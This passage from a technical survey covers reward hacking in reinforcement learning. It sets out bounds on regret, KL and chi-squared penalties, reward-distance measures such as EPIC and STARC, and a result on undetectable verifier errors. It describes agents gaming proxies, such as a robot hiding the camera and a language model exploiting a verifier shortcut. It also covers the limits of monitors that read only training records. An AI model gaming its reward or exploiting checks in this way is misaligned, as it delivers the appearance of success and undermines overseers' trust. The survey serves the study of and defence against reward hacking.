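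The result changes if only finitely many policies are possible. There is then always an unhackable proxy that does not rank the policies exactly as the true reward does. One can be found by gradually altering the true reward until two policies tie, just before their order would reverse. This proxy is unhackable because a tie does not contradict the true reward's ranking. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its corrected reward is unhackable for a set of just two policies, the best one for that reward and the reference policy. The proof does not cover the intermediate policies that training passes through.

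### Small average error, large loss

Hackability is a yes-or-no property, so theorists measure the damage by regret, which is the true return of the best possible policy minus that of the policy being evaluated. Regret equals the shortfall if the oracle-trained control has found the best policy.

A reward model's average error on its data limits regret only if the data cover the behaviour the agent might choose. In an invented example, a robot draping a cloth can finish in one of three states.

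| Final state | Share of data | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth over the box | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Cloth half over the box | 39% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Cloth hiding the camera | 1% | 0 | 1.1 |

The average error is only 0.011, but the best policy for the learned reward always hides the camera, so its regret is 1, the largest possible. A lower error target would not prevent this if the data distribution could also change. For any target above zero, there is a distribution in which the third state is rare enough for the same mistake to meet the target.

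The conclusion reverses if the data distribution is fixed first. Let e be the average absolute error and m the share of the rarest state. Then

regret ≤ e / m

The agent can prefer a worse state to the best one only if the reward errors on those two states add up to at least the true difference between them. Each state makes up at least a fraction m of the data, so the average error must then be at least m times that difference. In the example, any average error below 0.01 guarantees that the robot drapes the cloth properly. With a million equally common states, the same guarantee would need an average error below one in a million. The bound is therefore little use for language models, which can produce far more answers than any dataset contains.

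More data does not always close the gap. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study reward models that are weighted sums of known features, fitted to comparisons by the Bradley-Terry formula. As the number of comparisons grows, the estimated reward converges to the true one under a measure of error that gives little weight to differences the data rarely test. But in one of their examples, which has four actions, the policy that maximizes the estimated reward gets at least 0.1 less true reward on average than the best policy, at every sample size.

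Their remedy is pessimism, which lowers the estimated reward of actions that the data cover poorly. With 1,000 examples in the cloth task, a penalty of 1 divided by the square root of each state's count gives adjusted rewards of 0.96, 0.45 and 0.78, so the robot drapes the cloth properly. In the four-action problem, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

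The guarantee requires data that cover the best policy well, but they need not cover every bad policy. *Iterative Data Smoothing* (2024) notes that it also requires bounded rewards, which a neural network may not provide. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) proves similar bounds for greedy and pessimistic policies, but these also guarantee nothing where coverage fails.

### What a penalty for moving away guarantees

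A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards a reward model's mistakes. Wahi gives a bound for rewards whose errors lie in a range of width M:

change in proxy gap ≤ M × √(KL / 2)

If a policy has a small KL divergence from the starting policy, the two give any set of outputs nearly the same probability, so the average of a bounded error cannot differ much between them.

The bound also limits how much true return a penalised policy can lose. The optimal policy under a penalty of weight b must raise the proxy return by at least b × KL, since otherwise staying at the start would be better. Subtracting the largest possible change in the proxy gap gives

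change in true return ≥ b × KL − M × √(KL / 2) ≥ −M² / (8b)

Suppose the cloth robot starts by reaching the three states as often as they appear in the data, for a true return of about 0.80. The errors run from 0 to 1.1, so M is 1.1. At b = 1, the true return can fall by at most 0.15, and it rises to 0.85. At b = 0.1, the true return rises to 0.95, the best result, but the penalty is too weak for the bound to be useful, since it allows a fall of 1.5, more than the whole scale. At b = 0.02, the true return drops to 0.29.

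*Correlated Proxies* (2024) obtains a guarantee of improvement by penalising a different measure of distance, the chi-squared divergence:

chi-squared divergence = average of (new probability / starting probability − 1)²

The average is over the starting policy's behaviour. Chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL divergence when a policy moves to behaviour that was rare under the starting policy. For example, switching entirely to hiding the camera gives a KL divergence of 4.6 and a chi-squared divergence of 99.

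A short calculation shows how the guarantee arises. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the starting policy's behaviour, and assume it is positive. With both rewards measured in standard deviations, the proxy is r times the true reward plus an error uncorrelated with it. A new policy can raise the average of that error by at most √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared divergence), so

gain in true return ≥ (gain in proxy return − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared divergence)) / r

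In the cloth example, r is 0.91. For a policy that always drapes the cloth properly, the formula guarantees a gain in true return of at least 0.13, and the actual gain is 0.21. Wahi's bound could not rule out a loss for the same policy. For a policy that always hides the camera, the formula allows a fall of up to 0.85, close to the actual fall of 0.80.

In tasks with many steps, *Correlated Proxies* applies the penalty to how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there, because small changes in action probabilities can lead an agent to entirely new states. In every environment tested, policies trained this way earned more true reward than policies trained with the usual penalty on action probabilities. A developer needs some true rewards to estimate r, and could get them by labelling a sample of the starting policy's behaviour.

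Wahi's bound fails if errors can be arbitrarily large. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the outcome then depends on how quickly large errors become rare. If errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of large errors falls more slowly than exponentially with their size, some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty but are no more useful than the starting policy.

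Suppose the chance that an output's error exceeds t is 1/t². Moving 0.01% of the policy's probability to outputs with errors above a million raises the average error by at least about 100, with a KL divergence of only 0.002. If errors instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would need a KL divergence of at least 5,000. When errors are light-tailed, weakening the KL penalty can make the optimal policy arbitrarily useful. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the scores consistent with light tails, which may be one reason KL penalties have often worked.

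### Comparing rewards without training an agent

Training an agent on a learned reward mixes the reward's faults with those of the training. A direct comparison avoids this, but it has to ignore differences that don't matter. If an agent discounts future rewards by a factor g per step and the task never ends, three changes leave its best policy unchanged:

- **Adding a constant c** to every reward raises every policy's return by c / (1 − g).
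- **Rescaling** by a positive number multiplies every return by that number.
- **Shaping** gives each state s a potential P(s) and adds g × P(next state) − P(s) to each step's reward. What one step adds, the next takes away.

For example, if g is 0.9 and a corridor has a potential of 5, with 0 everywhere else, entering the corridor adds 4.5 to the reward. Leaving it one step later subtracts 5, or 4.5 after discounting, so the agent gains nothing from the detour. The first rule fails if an agent can end or prolong an episode, as with GAIL's always-positive reward.

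Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, remove all three differences with EPIC, the distance that Tien and colleagues used to check their reward models. Its first step standardises the reward R for moving from state s to state s' by action a:

R(s, a, s') + average of [g × R(s', A, S') − R(s, A, S') − g × R(S, A, S')]

Here S, S' and A are states and actions drawn at random from distributions that the researcher chooses. If shaping lowers every reward for leaving s by 1, it lowers R(s, a, s') and the subtracted term R(s, A, S') equally, and the two changes cancel. The second step computes the correlation between the standardised rewards over a chosen set of transitions and turns it into

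distance = √((1 − correlation) / 2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Gleave and colleagues prove that the regret of the best policy for one reward, measured by the other, is at most a constant times this distance. The constant includes a factor K, the maximum number of times more common a transition can be under either reward's best policy than in the chosen data. If the best policy for the learned reward produces transitions that are absent from the data, no finite K exists and the guarantee no longer applies.

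They demonstrated the danger with Mirage, a reward designed to make such measures misleading. It equals the true reward in a maze except near one out-of-the-way spot, where it is higher than at the goal. The table compares it with three learned rewards. Agents trained on the true reward averaged a return of −5.2.

| Reward | Distance, random behaviour | Distance, expert behaviour | Distance, mixture of both | True return of new agent |
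|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned by a discriminator | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

When measured only on random or only on expert behaviour, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than every learned reward did. Only the mixture of the two went past the wall often enough, and strayed far enough from the goal, to reveal Mirage's flaw. EPIC can also detect a relearning failure, as it did for the discriminator's reward. The policy trained alongside the discriminator had a return of −5.4, but a new agent trained on the finished reward failed, as the large EPIC distance suggested.

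EPIC's first step also combines states and actions that may never occur together. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that this step evaluates a learned reward on inputs outside its training data, where the reward is inaccurate.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the environment's dynamics to remove one more irrelevant difference. If an action leads to either of two rooms with equal probability, paying 1 in both rooms is equivalent to paying 2 in one and 0 in the other. Two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by shaping, positive rescaling and this kind of redistribution. A STARC distance removes all of these in three steps:

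1. Replace each reward with how much better the action is than the average action of some fixed policy, counting future rewards.
2. Divide the result by its overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the two results.

In any environment with finitely many states and actions, a STARC distance gives upper and lower bounds on regret, which is the true return lost by switching to a policy that scores higher under the learned reward. As a share of the range of true returns, this loss is at most U × distance for every such switch and at least L × distance for some switch. U and L are positive constants that depend on the environment and the version of the distance.

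The upper limit holds because returns are weighted sums of visits. Each reward therefore has a direction in the space of possible visits, and two rewards with nearly the same direction cannot disagree by much. STARC measures the disagreement that makes a pair of rewards hackable.

EPIC has neither guarantee. It can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies in the same order. Its regret bound scales with the size of the rewards, which can be huge even when the best and worst policies have similar returns.

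Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, a STARC distance had a correlation of 0.856 with regret, and EPIC had a correlation of 0.778. In a simulated robot-arm task, the distance had to be estimated from samples. The estimates ranked four test rewards as expected, but a reward equivalent to the true one got a distance of 0.90 instead of 0. Both methods also need the true reward or a trusted substitute, so they are mainly useful for testing ways of learning rewards.

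### What training records cannot reveal

During ordinary training on a verifier, nobody has the true reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that, without it, nobody can tell from the training record alone whether the verifier accepts wrong answers, even if the record includes every question, answer, verdict and model update. Their analysis assumes that the verifier accepts every correct answer.

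The proof compares two possible worlds in which the verifier gives the same verdicts. Every accepted answer is correct in the first world, but some are wrong in the second. If a training run in each world starts from the same model and uses the same random choices, both runs draw the same question, produce the same answer, receive the same verdict and make the same update at every step. Their records are identical, so a monitor that reads only the record must raise the alarm in both worlds or in neither, which means its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate.

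We can know that some accepted answers are wrong without knowing which ones. If two programs give different outputs but both pass the available tests, either could be the correct one, and the test record would be the same. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on that record can guarantee fewer accepted errors without the risk of accepting fewer correct answers.

Training doesn't reliably favour the correct answer either. Moya and colleagues analyse a case with one correct answer, one accepted wrong answer and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable score. Whenever the accepted wrong answer starts out more likely than the correct one, exact gradient training increases its share of accepted answers, even though both earn the same reward. Under the optimal policy with a KL penalty, the ratio of their probabilities would stay the same.

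Audits overcome this limit by revealing whether particular accepted answers are correct, which rules out some of the possible worlds. Moya and colleagues use audits to adjust each update so that audited errors become less likely. They remove any part of the adjustment that would change how fast total acceptance grows, so probability moves from accepted errors to correct answers. They prove that this works if the audits cover every accepted error the policy produces and the adjustment is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the verifier's reward.

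The test used a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, which had to replace each digit in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of the accepted answers raised it to 95.2%. The labels in this test were perfect, and the errors all came from one obvious shortcut.

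The impossibility result rules out a guarantee for a monitor that has no information about the task beyond the verdicts, but a monitor may still work. Knowing that a single brace cannot solve a mathematics problem, for example, eliminates many of the possible worlds.

### Where training on a proxy went well

Many agents in earlier sections learned well from rewards that are hackable under the unhackability theorem. In the theorem, hackability depends on every pair of policies, but a training run passes through only a few policies. Skalse and colleagues point out that a behaviour with low proxy return and high true return makes the proxy hackable even if training would never find that behaviour. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

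Regret also cannot explain why some agents trained on a learned reward did better than their controls, because it compares a policy with the best one for the true reward, which no policy can beat. Theorems about optimal policies don't account for how a learned reward can guide training when the true reward is sparse.

Most of these theorems also assume a fixed reward model, but the bound e / m helps to explain why updating the model with correct labels can work. If the cloth robot began hiding the camera in half its attempts, and those attempts became the training data, the hidden-camera state's share of the data would rise from 1% to 50%. With an average error of 0.011, the error on that state could then be at most 0.022, instead of 1.1.

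Stopping training early to guard against the worst case loses reward when the proxy would have done little harm. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) derives a rule that stops training before the true return can fall. The rule prevented a fall in every test, but the average loss of reward ranged from 10% to 44% across environments.
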